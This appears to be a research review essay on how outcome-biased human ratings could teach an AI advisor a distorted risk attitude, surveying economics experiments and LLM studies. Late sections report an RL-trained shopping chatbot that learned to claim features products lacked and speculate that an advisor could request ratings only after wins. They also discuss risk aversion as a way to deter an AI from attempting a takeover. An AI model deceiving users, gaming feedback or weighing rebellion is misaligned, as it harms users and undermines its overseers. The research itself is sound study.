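Comparing results can also reward an option that is worse by any reasonable standard. Take two options and three equally likely states of the world:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 19 | 29 | 0 | 16 |

A's best, middle and worst results each beat B's corresponding result, so economists say that A *first-order stochastically dominates* B. If the owner sees only the chosen option's result, A gets the higher mean rating under any rating curve that gives more points for more money, however the curve bends.

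But B beats A in two states out of three. An owner who sees both results and gives a thumbs-up when the recommended option did better will approve of B two thirds of the time and A one third. Training on her ratings would favour B.

If the owner rates the full margin instead, A averages +4 and B −4, because A's lead of 30 in state 3 outweighs its two deficits of 9. B averages higher only if ratings grow slowly enough with the margin. If she rates by the square root of the margin, B averages +0.17 and A −0.17. A short rating scale can also give B the higher average. If ratings stop increasing at a margin of 15, B averages +1 and A −1.

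### Bonuses for the worse lottery

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, tested whether people reward options like B. The experiment had 282 participants in Toulouse, half of them agents and half principals. Each agent chose one of two lotteries for a principal, and a virtual wheel of fortune settled both. The principal then gave a €10 bonus to that agent or to another picked at random. Of the principals, 73 could base the bonus on the results of both lotteries, and the other 68 only on the agent's choice.

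There were four main pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the prizes were:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 |
| Worse | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 |

The better lottery pays 45 cents more at every rank, but the worse one pays more in two states out of three. Loewenfeld also used a version that rearranged the worse lottery's prizes so that the better one paid more in two states. This changes which prizes occur in the same state, but not the prizes or odds of either lottery.

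Principals knew which lottery was better, and picked it in 94% of cases across the four pairs when they chose for themselves. Those who decided on the bonus without seeing results gave it to 86% of agents who chose the better lottery and 34% of those who chose the worse one. But for the pair in the table, principals who saw the results gave the bonus 61% of the time for the better lottery and 67% of the time for the worse one.

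The result strongly affected whether agents got the bonus. An agent who chose the better lottery got it 90% of the time in state 1, where that lottery won, and 24% of the time in state 3. Of the 73 principals who saw results, 22 rewarded the worse lottery more often even though they chose the better one for themselves. Only 3 did so when the prizes were rearranged. Of the 68 principals who didn't see results, 6 did so with the original arrangement and 4 with the rearranged prizes.

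The reversal was small, though, and occurred in a pair where the better lottery was worth only 45 cents more. In the pair where it was worth €5.23 more, agents had a stronger incentive to choose it. Loewenfeld also tested whether rearranging the prizes changed the agents' incentives more when principals saw the results. The evidence was clear for one pair (p = 0.002), borderline for two (p = 0.06 and 0.09) and absent for the fourth.

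The result also goes against regret theory, which assumes that regret grows more than proportionally with the amount missed. A regretful owner would therefore care most about state 3, where B earns 0 and A would have earned 30. Loewenfeld points out that this makes the worse option less attractive rather than more.

### How many raters would have to judge this way?

Loewenfeld models a principal who puts a weight w on the difference between the two results and 1 − w on the difference between the two means. The principal rewards the agent if the weighted sum favours the chosen lottery. In the example with A and B, B leads by 9 in states 1 and 2, while A's mean is 4 higher. The principal rewards B in those two states if

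9w > 4(1 − w)

or w > 0.31. Loewenfeld's estimate for a single representative principal is 0.59, which would be more than enough for B to win.

But few principals were close to this average. About 42% had a weight above 0.9, and 18% had one below 0.1. Suppose a share f of raters consider only which option did better, and the rest always approve of A and never of B. The approval rates are then 1 − 2f/3 for A and 2f/3 for B, so raters approve of B more often only if f is above 75%. Loewenfeld estimates f at 66% in one version of the model and at 80% in a version that fits the data better. These estimates fall on either side of 75%, so it is unclear which option such a group would favour for a pair like A and B.

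The mix of raters also matters. Principals who did better on a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, gave less weight to the results, as did those who took longer to decide.

### The agents saw the incentive but mostly ignored it

Agents predicted the principals' behavior well. In two of the four pairs, most agents whose principals would see results expected the worse lottery to give them a better chance of the bonus, but only when it beat the other lottery in two of the three states. If anything, agents overestimated how much results would count. The estimated weight they expected principals to place on results was 0.79, compared with the principals' 0.59.

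Even so, most agents chose the better lottery. The clearest sign of an effect was in one pair of lotteries, where 68.5% of agents chose the better one when principals would see the results, compared with 81.6% when principals wouldn't. Many agents probably hadn't thought about the bonus before choosing, since they took about 15 seconds over their first choice but 55 seconds to state their expectations when asked.

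After stating their expectations, some agents did act on the incentive. Among those who expected the worse lottery to pay off, everyone with the lowest score on the reflection test still chose the better lottery, but only 29% of those with the top score did. Economics students were also more likely to follow the incentive. These groups were small, and Loewenfeld can't rule out that some agents felt obliged to do what was best for the principal.

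A later study, Loewenfeld's *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (2025), is closer to how a policy learns. Loewenfeld planned to recruit 880 people. In one condition, agents face the same choice 15 times with the same principal and find out each time whether they got the bonus, so they could come to choose the worse lottery more often without working out why it pays. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), lists the study as completed, but in February 2026 it still listed no paper or public data. The University of Vienna's page on Loewenfeld's research lists no publication from the study either.

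The thesis mentions pilot data from people who chose repeatedly for themselves and saw the results each time. At first, their choices hardly depended on which of the lotteries' results occurred together, but after a while most people's choices did.

### What a policy would learn from such comparisons

If ratings depend mainly on whether the advice beat the rejected option, the mean-rating rule implies that a policy trained on them will learn to give advice that often beats the rejected option. This is an inference from experiments on people, since neither Gurdal and colleagues nor Loewenfeld trained a model.

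Favoring options that win often differs from both simple risk aversion and simple risk seeking. Three gambles illustrate this when compared with the standing order, which always earns 2. One of them, the mirror image of the contract bid, earns 4.4 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 27.6.

| Gamble | Mean | Chance of beating the standing order | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 3 | 50% | neither |
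| Contract bid | 1.2 | 10% | standing order |
| Mirror image of the bid | 1.2 | 90% | mirror image |

A risk-averse policy would turn down both the bid and the same gamble with gains and losses swapped. A policy that learned to win often would refuse a small chance of a large gain but accept a small chance of a large loss.

It would also undervalue protection. Loewenfeld gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike that voters will see as a waste of money in any year without a flood. The shop owner might feel the same about a $40 warranty on a machine with a 10% chance of needing a $500 repair. The warranty saves her $10 on average, but nine times out of ten she would have done better without it.

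Many developers collect comparisons from the start by showing raters two answers and asking which is better. They commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each option so that the difference between two scores is the log odds of one beating the other. If owners saw the results of both A and B and picked the higher one, B would win with odds of 2 to 1 and score 0.69 more than A. With equal starting probabilities, the policy would recommend B two thirds of the time under a KL penalty of β = 1 and 99.9% of the time under β = 0.1.

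A third option can change this without making A any more popular than B. Suppose C pays 28, 0 and 9 in the three states. It has the lowest mean, 12.3, but it beats B in two states and loses to A in two. If owners compare all three pairs equally often, each option wins half its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score.

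## Do current language models show risk attitudes that ratings could explain?

Recent studies have measured risk attitudes in language models, and most of the models tested lean towards caution. Harsh outcome-conditioned ratings would make a model cautious, but so would other parts of its training, and no published study seems to have separated these causes. Ratings may not be the explanation, because people who rate chatbot answers seldom see how the advice turned out and so have few chances to penalise bad luck.

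### Twelve models choose a portfolio

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models hundreds of choices between two investment portfolios. Each prompt listed the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations, and the model had to answer with a single letter. For open models, the researchers read the internal scores for "A" and "B" directly. For closed ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they mostly asked each question many times and counted the answers. They then fitted

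V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent. A risk-neutral model would have β = 0, and a larger β means more risk aversion.

β was positive for all twelve models, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a portfolio that returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. By these estimates, Qwen would accept a standard deviation of 35% if the average return rose to 11.1%, while Ministral would want 15.2%.

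Lopsided ratings could produce caution of this size. For returns that average zero with a standard deviation of 30%, the two models' penalties match those of a kinked rating curve with λ of about 1.2 and 1.9. Measuring how the penalty changes with σ would reveal more about its source, since the penalty grows with σ under a kinked curve and with σ² under this formula. The formula fits the open models' scores well (R² from 0.89 to 0.98), but Buchanan and Foster didn't compare its fit with that of a kinked curve.

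The models preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk, and they rarely contradicted themselves across choices. But irrelevant changes to the prompt affected how strongly they preferred one option to another. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one letter. The researchers cancelled this bias by asking each question again with the letters swapped. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two should not have changed the odds between those two, but it shifted them by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. The finding that all twelve models are risk-averse is therefore more reliable than the exact size of β for any of them.

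### Does the attitude carry over between tasks?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone through unseen wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and also made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Having both measures distinguishes a model that rates the danger higher from one that acts more cautiously at the same danger rating.

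The six models ranked in the same order of caution in the medical and investment tasks. Five of them kept that order in the drone task, but Grok 4 went from the most cautious model to the most aggressive. It was also one of the least consistent when the researchers repeated the same situation.

A stable order suggests that the differences between models aren't just effects of one prompt. But Sun and colleagues say that behavior alone can't separate the effects of training text, model design and reward models on those differences. The medical task also penalized underrating a patient's urgency more heavily than overrating it, so some caution there was good strategy.

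The models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training on averaged human feedback, but they had no versions of the same models without that training to compare them with.

### Models before and after post-training

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models from different training stages. Base models have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned models were trained further to follow requests. A third group, which the paper calls "RLHF-aligned", consists of a maths model and a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

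Wang and colleagues gave each model a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. They repeated the test with prompts that encouraged caution or aggression. Separately, they recorded the models' choices between lotteries and looked for the utility function that best predicted those choices.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
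|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60.1% |

With the neutral prompt, all six scores fell in the test's "average" band. The instruction-tuned models scored 2 to 4 points below their base versions, a small shift towards caution. They differed more in consistency, as a utility function predicted their lottery choices much better than it predicted the base models' choices. The instruction-tuned models also responded more to the cautious and aggressive prompts.

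The comparison provides little evidence about ratings, because neither model in the third group is a general assistant trained on people's preferences. The instruction-tuned Llama is closer to one, since Meta trained it on human preference comparisons as well as example answers. The third group's poor fit may be due more to maths and reasoning training than to RLHF.

### Other sources of caution

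Models might learn caution from human text, much of which presumably advises people to be careful with their savings. Base models can test this, because they haven't been trained on ratings, so ratings can't explain their risk attitudes. Wang and colleagues' base models scored about the same as the other models on the questionnaire. However, a model that answered almost at random would also score near the middle, and the base models' erratic lottery choices suggest they may have done so.

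Safety training is a better-supported explanation. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data about being harmless, helpful and honest. When they asked the fine-tuned model to describe its own risk preference, 98% of its answers were risk-averse, a large shift from the original model. It also invested less, and telling it to love risk didn't easily reverse the change. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), a later version of the paper covering 50 models, a 10% rise in ethics scores reduced risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

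The Mistral experiment changes only the fine-tuning data, so it gives causal evidence that a model can become cautious without anyone rating the results of its advice. How cautious it became is harder to judge. In one test, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it at even odds of doubling or losing the stake. This earns nothing on average, so even a slightly risk-averse investor would put in nothing. The fully tuned model also stopped making useful forecasts of companies' investment, with an average score of 0.001 compared with 0.124 for the original, so some of its apparent risk aversion may come from giving the same bland answer to every question.

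Task wording also affects measured risk attitudes. The cautious and aggressive prompts moved the instruction-tuned Llama's score by 27 points, while instruction tuning moved it by about 2. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave models a persona and checked whether their choices suited it. The models did reasonably well in simple settings and worse in complex ones. A measured risk attitude may therefore partly reflect the persona the model has adopted.

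Rewards for correct answers could have the opposite effect, since they can encourage guessing. Training on maths problems might also teach a model to treat a gamble as an exercise whose right answer is the option with the highest mean payoff. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik studied 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and report that reasoning models and conversational models differ in their risky choices. Correctness rewards could explain this difference, but it could also arise because reasoning models work through the arithmetic before they answer.

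### Changing only the rating curve

To test whether asymmetric ratings cause risk aversion, a researcher could train several copies of one model on the same decisions and change only the rating function g. One copy would get straight ratings, another would get ratings with λ = 2, and a third would get ratings that reward only profits above 8. The researcher would draw the result of every option in advance, so that each copy had the same luck, and would leave out group normalization. The copies should also end up equally far from the starting model, so that the size of the ratings doesn't affect the comparison.

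The copies would then face new gambles on other subjects, worded differently and with the order of the options swapped. Some of these gambles could distinguish the effect of a kinked rating curve from a general tendency to avoid uncertainty. For instance, raising every outcome in the shop owner's example by 6 removes all the losses. A copy that learned the λ = 2 curve should then switch to the new product, while one that learned only to avoid uncertainty should not.

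Mohamadi and colleagues' abstention experiments used training similar to asymmetric outcome-conditioned ratings, but their questions had fixed answers and didn't test how the models chose between gambles.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, keep the reward model fixed and vary how training uses its scores. Instead of the average reward of all responses, their method maximizes the average of the worst fraction α, which equals the highest value, over all thresholds η, of

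η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − G, 0) ]

where G is a response's reward after the KL penalty. Each point below η costs 1/α points, while points above it earn nothing. With α = 0.1, for example, a response that falls one point short costs ten. This is a kinked curve that goes completely flat above its reference point, and training adjusts the reference point along with the policy.

The user can set α after training. A single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each α, and it worked at values of α not used in training. Building α into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. However, the bad outcomes in these experiments are harmful responses, which the model can avoid by writing something else. The experiments don't test whether a model set to a low α would turn down the contract bid.

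### Training a risk attitude on purpose

Wang and colleagues trained models directly on choices between pairs of lotteries, which they generated from a target utility function. One target was loss-averse, with λ = 2.25 and a reference point of 500. The more successful method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On new pairs of lotteries, the trained models matched the loss-averse target's choices 85% to 93% of the time. The target itself would score only 94.7%, because its choices are partly random. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, without training, didn't work.

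The attitude carried over less well to other tasks. With four lotteries to choose from, agreement with the loss-averse target fell to between 71% and 79%, against a ceiling of 84%. The researchers also gave a questionnaire about five areas of life to models trained on risk-averse and risk-seeking targets. The models differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life.

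Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to set β almost exactly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model started at about 0.009, and training towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 produced values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both misses are tiny but exceed three standard errors, so Buchanan and Foster are wrong to say that the targets lie within their 95% confidence intervals. They tested the models on portfolio choices that were absent from the training data but had the same format, so the result doesn't show that the attitude would carry over to other decisions.

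Neither experiment used outcome-conditioned ratings. The target function scored each gamble by its odds, before the outcome was known, so luck did not affect the training data. The experiments show that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude towards gambles, but not that asymmetric ratings of lucky and unlucky advice would do so.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) describes a way to change a model's risk attitude without retraining, by altering its internal activity while it runs. The effect carried over to tasks quite unlike the choices the researchers had used to work out the alteration.

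In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-8B risk-averse on small gambles and then offered it astronomically large ones. Its risk aversion partly carried over. The researchers hope that a risk-averse AI with bad goals would cooperate for a modest reward instead of gambling on a rebellion.

With the same aim, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models on a written character. The description consists of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as one saying that extra money has steeply diminishing value for the model. One copy of the model keeps this text in its prompt. A second copy, without the text, answers open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and training makes its word probabilities more like those of the first. The target utility is

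u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

with x in dollars. Under this curve, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. It is an extreme attitude for a business. The shop owner's new product would be as bad as a certain loss of about $3,930, although it earns $3,000 on average.

The training questions never used the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The character-trained models were still competitive on the test with models trained directly on such menus. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for instance by replacing the numbers with words like "likely" or requiring the model to act through a software tool. With the new formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the menus. For the two Gemma models, menu training did as well as character training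 or better.

The training also had unwanted effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a set designed to test how closely it matched the target. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

The Gemma models' caution transferred strongly from money to computing time, but only weakly to saving lives or handling a user's money. The weak transfer to a user's money may be partly deliberate, because the written character is cautious only with the model's own resources and otherwise follows the user's risk preferences. An advisor trained on the shop owner's ratings would learn from decisions about her money, so these experiments don't show how far its caution would spread.

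## Should the learned risk attitude be corrected, and how?

At λ = 2, the shop owner's ratings train the advisor to recommend the standing order over the new product. This recommendation costs her $1,000 per decision on average, so it is a mistake unless she would give up that money to avoid the losses. Her ratings don't show which she prefers, because an owner who hates losing money could give the same scores as one who merely blames the advisor for bad luck.

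If the caution is a mistake, the choice of remedy matters, because some methods that remove the noise of luck leave the bias untouched.

### When harsh ratings express a preference

An owner who takes off two points for every $1,000 lost may really mind losses that much. She may have rent due, or lie awake after a bad month. An advisor that recommended the product anyway would replace her attitude to risk with the developer's.

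In the abstract of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Rethink Priorities asks which attitudes to risk should guide an AI agent and what limits, if any, developers should put on the range of attitudes. An agent acts with little supervision, while a chatbot mostly affects the world through people who decide what to do with its answers. The shop owner can overrule a cautious chatbot only if it mentions the new product.

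A developer could check whether a rater's harsh ratings match her preference by asking her to choose knowing the odds but not the outcome. If she picks the standing order, her choice agrees with her ratings and the advisor should respect both. If she picks the product and still punishes the advisor when it fails, her ratings reflect something besides her preference. Loewenfeld's principals showed this kind of mismatch when they chose the better lottery for themselves but rewarded agents for choosing the worse one. So did Gillenkirch and Velthuis's clients, who gave nearly identical ratings whether they wanted high risk or low.

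Some harshness has nothing to do with luck, and a correction should leave it alone. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) gives extra weight to the criteria on which an answer does worst, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a dangerous omission. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 0.254 on a medical test, compared with 0.207 from averaging the criteria. The method penalizes unevenness within a single answer, and an owner who marks the advisor down heavily for a false claim does much the same.

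### Blame from people with nothing to lose

If harsh ratings only expressed the rater's own dislike of losing money, raters with no money at stake shouldn't give them. Brownback and Kuhn (2019) tested this in *Understanding Outcome Bias* with a game where the principal could see exactly what the agent had done.

The principal won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw how many he had bought, and could then pay 25 cents for each dollar she took away from him, up to $4. The roll gave her no new information about his effort. Pairs changed in each of the session's 13 rounds, so she also had no reason to build a reputation.

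Principals who saw the die first took away about $1.50 on average after a loss and $0.50 after a win. With effort held constant, a loss cost the agent $0.67, and each number he hadn't bought cost him $0.36. A loss therefore had the same effect as a 1.4 standard deviation drop in effort.

Brownback and Kuhn then had 99 people recruited online set the punishments. They paid from their own small endowment and gained nothing when the principal won. A loss raised their punishment by $0.28 and each missing number by $0.20, so bad luck again increased punishment as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Replacing the shop owner with a panel of neutral raters would therefore not obviously help.

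The third parties might have felt the loss on the principal's behalf. But another experiment suggests that people also misread the agent. Brownback and Kuhn showed 100 people one round, including how many numbers the agent bought, and paid them for guessing the agent's average purchases over all 13 rounds. A win raised the guess by 0.16 numbers, as much as 0.25 standard deviations of extra effort would have. Brownback and Kuhn see biased beliefs as one cause of the punishment. But the effect on beliefs is much smaller than the effect on punishment, so biased beliefs probably aren't the only cause.

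Punishment also backfired when agents had already bought all four numbers. Each dollar of it then lowered their next purchase by about 0.2 numbers, whereas it raised the next purchase by 0.12 when they had bought fewer than four.

These experiments can't be used to estimate λ, because participants could punish but not reward. Agents also didn't choose between safe and risky options, since buying numbers always improved the odds. Brownback and Kuhn remark that clients tend to sue financial advisers only after bad luck, and that advisers therefore put too much into low-risk investments. This is the mean-rating rule applied to people, but Brownback and Kuhn don't test this claim.

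### One large decision or many small ones

Even sincere caution can cost the owner too much money. Suppose she faces 50 independent decisions like this one over a few years. The standing orders would earn her 100. The new products would earn 150 on average, with a 16% chance of earning less than the standing orders and about a 0.1% chance of losing money overall. An owner who dislikes losses could happily accept those odds, but because she rates one result at a time, her ratings would train the advisor to turn down all 50 products.

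She may not have enough money to absorb losses until the results average out. If she has only 3 in reserve, the first failure closes the shop before later products can make up for it. The same goes for a single decision that is large compared with everything else she owns. In these cases, respecting her aversion to loss means recommending the standing order, even though its mean is lower.

For a developer with thousands of shops following the advice, wins and losses nearly average out, but a shop that loses 4 gets nothing from another shop's gain of 10. A developer who corrected the policy to maximize average profit across shops would ask each owner to bear risks that only the developer can spread.

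### AI systems that are cautious on purpose

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a risk-averse AI with bad goals might choose a modest reward over a rebellion, a consideration separate from how well the AI gives advice. If such an AI were risk-neutral about resources and gave itself a 50% chance of seizing control, people would have to offer it more than half of all the resources in the universe to make cooperation more attractive.

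A risk-averse AI would take far less money to satisfy. Forethought's main example is an AI with the utility curve that Dhoot and colleagues targeted, shifted up by 1 so that $0 has a utility of 0 and no amount of money reaches 1. This AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything. Spread over time, that payment comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought doesn't recommend unlimited risk aversion, because an AI whose curve flattens much faster would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

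Forethought acknowledges that the proposal gives no protection against an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed, and that the caution must carry over from small training gambles to an enormous real one. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it carried over only partly. In a forum discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal admits being unsure whether such training would hold for superintelligent systems. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was this averse to risk might also disobey an instruction that would almost certainly help people, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

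None of this justifies leaving the shop owner's advisor as it is, because the proposed caution covers resources the AI itself controls, and the profit from the new product belongs to her. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but has bonuses that encourage nearly risk-neutral trades with the fund's money.

On Forethought's utility curve, payments of about $29, $69 and $139 give the AI utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If it received these payments for equally spaced low, middle and high profits, it would value a coin flip between the low and high profits the same as the middle profit. The gaps between payments grow to offset the flattening of the AI's utility curve.

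Harsh ratings would be a poor way to get the safety benefit. They train a model to be cautious with a client's money, but Dhoot and colleagues found weak transfer between a model's own money and a user's, so this caution may not carry over to the model's own money.

### Average the outcomes, not the ratings

Suppose the owner's caution is a mistake, because she would pick the new product herself or because she makes many such decisions. The table gives the mean ratings at λ = 2 under several remedies, assuming whoever applies them knows the true odds and the owner's curve.

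| Remedy | Safe | Risky | Long shot | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | Safe |
| Average the ratings of many simulated futures | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | Safe |
| Subtract luck from the finished rating | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | Safe |
| Rate ten results as one total (per decision) | 2 | 2.92 | 0.50 | Risky |
| Halve negative ratings | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | Risky |
| Subtract luck from the outcome before rating | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | Risky |

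A developer might simulate the outcome of each recommendation many times, collect a rating for every simulated future, and average the ratings. Averaging reduces noise, but the result approaches the mean rating, which is the wrong target. More simulation therefore makes training favor the standing order, the worse option, more consistently. The new product outscores it half the time with one simulated future, 38% of the time with an average of ten, and 14% of the time with an average of a hundred.

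With pooling, the owner adds ten independent results together before rating them, and rates only the total. Ten new products earn 30 on average, and the total is negative only if at most two of them sell, which has a probability of 5.5%. The expected loss on the total is 0.82, so the mean rating is 30 − 0.82 = 29.18, or about 2.92 per decision, while ten standing orders still get 2 each.

She could pool fewer than ten results. Pooling two brings the new product level with the standing order, at 2 per decision, and pooling three raises it to 2.5. If she judges results against what the standing orders would have earned, a new product rated on its own averages −2, compared with 0 for the standing order. Pooling ten puts the new product ahead by about 0.52 per decision. Pooling doesn't make the advisor reckless, because the long shot comes last in every case.

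Pooling requires the products to succeed or fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, for example because a recession would sink all ten, the total is either 100 or −40, and the mean rating falls back to 1 per decision. The owner must also rate the total rather than each result. If she sees a list of ten results and takes off double points for each failure, this is the same as averaging her individual ratings. The figure of 2.92 is a prediction from her rating curve, and real raters might not apply the same curve to a total.

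Pooling also wouldn't change the ranking for some kinds of cautious owner. Forethought's utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, so an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Citing a 1963 result by the economist Paul Samuelson, Forethought argues that an agent of this kind that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes all of them together. If the owner had this type of utility function and valued one new product the same as a certain profit of 0.73, she would value ten of them at 7.3, far below the 20 from standing orders. If her pooled ratings stay cautious, that is some evidence that she wants the caution.

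The number of results to pool should also depend on her situation. An owner who will face this choice once gets only one outcome, so showing her the total for ten shops would make the gamble look safer than it is for her. If her λ of 2 applies to her overall result, she should prefer the standing order for a single decision and new products for three or more decisions.

### Undoing the rating curve

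If a developer knows that the owner counts losses double, the program can halve every negative rating. The new product's failure then scores −4 instead of −8, its mean rating rises to 3, and training favours it again. The program must halve the individual ratings before fitting a reward model, because a reward model that has averaged 10 and −8 into 1 leaves no negative number to halve.

This correction depends on knowing which rating the owner considers neutral. Suppose she adds 5 to every rating out of politeness. The added constant wouldn't affect ordinary training, but it does affect the correction. The new product is now rated 15 or −3, and halving the negative rating gives a mean of 6.75, still below the standing order's 7. On a five-star scale, the developer would have to guess whether three stars means neutral.

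The correction depends just as much on λ, which fell from 1.85 to 1.07 when clients saw a ranking. A developer who measured 1.85, divided negative ratings by it, and later added a ranking would weight losses only 0.58 times as much as gains. A coin flip that wins or loses 10 would then have a mean rating of about 2.1, so training would favor a gamble that earns nothing on average over a standing order that earns 2 for certain.

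This correction doesn't work on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because they don't show how large the profit or loss was. Where the owner's ratings reflect her own aversion to loss, an accurate correction would remove that aversion along with the blame.

### Rating before the outcome

The owner could rate the advice on the day she gets it, before bad luck can lower her rating. She would judge the quality of its reasoning and the odds it describes.

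Brownback and Kuhn tested this by having some principals choose the punishment before they saw the die. Each number the agent didn't buy then cost him $0.57, compared with $0.36 when principals saw the die first. Brownback and Kuhn describe this response as twice as strong in their introduction, but it is 58% stronger in their regression, and the evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.08).

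Letting raters choose whether to see the outcome didn't work. In another version, principals could decide whether to see the die before setting the punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. Their punishments responded to effort less than anyone else's, changing by just $0.07 per number. Third parties looked less often, 72% of the time when it was free, and 22% paid to look. To get ratings free of luck, an app would have to collect them before showing the result, rather than offer a setting that hides it.

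Letting agents choose what the principal saw was worse. They revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% of them paid to show a win. Revealing a win lowered the punishment by $0.44. An AI advisor that decides when to ask for feedback could learn to be similarly selective. If it asked only after a profit, and the training program dropped unrated advice, the mean ratings would be 2 for the standing order, 10 for the new product and 30 for the contract bid. The harsh rating curve would never apply, and training would favour the long shot.

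Early ratings work best when a rater can judge the reasoning directly. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter forecaster without using outcomes as rewards. Another language model scored each stage of the forecaster's research on how well it searched, weighed evidence, drew inferences, set probabilities and kept notes. A fabricated fact or similar violation earned −1 regardless of the rest.

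Two training runs started from a version that had only imitated example research. The better run cut the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another 126. The other run improved less, and hardly improved on the second set, where it scored 0.160. On that set, the share of forecasts on the right side fell slightly in both runs, from 77.8% to 77.0%, so the Brier score improved because the probabilities were better.

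Chai and colleagues chose this method partly because bad reasoning had not shown up in outcomes. In 150 attempts at 30 live questions, advanced models predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained an error as when it didn't. That may mean outcomes are too noisy to judge reasoning by, but with so few questions, it could also mean that some of the errors did little harm.

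They also prove that a calibrated score of this kind leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and lowers its variance. A score is calibrated if it equals the average final reward, given everything known at that stage. If the final reward were the shop owner's rating, a calibrated score for the new product would be 1, and the policy would learn the same caution with less noise. To remove the bias, the developer would have to calibrate the score to profits instead.

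Raters who never see outcomes also can't learn from them. If everyone believes the new product has a 50% chance of selling but the true chance is 30%, its mean profit is 0.2, not the 3 they expect. Raters who don't see outcomes would keep recommending it, while a few dozen results would expose the error.

### Simulated hindsight

A more serious weakness of early ratings is that the rater has to predict the consequences of the chatbot's advice, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by making the advice sound better than it is. RLHS, a method by Liang and colleagues, addresses this by showing raters simulated consequences.

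Liang and colleagues' main setting was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The customer asks questions, then buys one or leaves. Leaving is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product earns 1. They set up similar tests with restaurants and online courses.

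A large language model played the customers and raters, and produced about 11,000 comparisons for each setting. It judged the conversation either immediately or after learning whether the purchase had the required feature. A small model trained with the PPO algorithm on the immediate judgments reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true utility fell to −0.71, because it had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the model was trained on the hindsight judgments, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility was 0.18.

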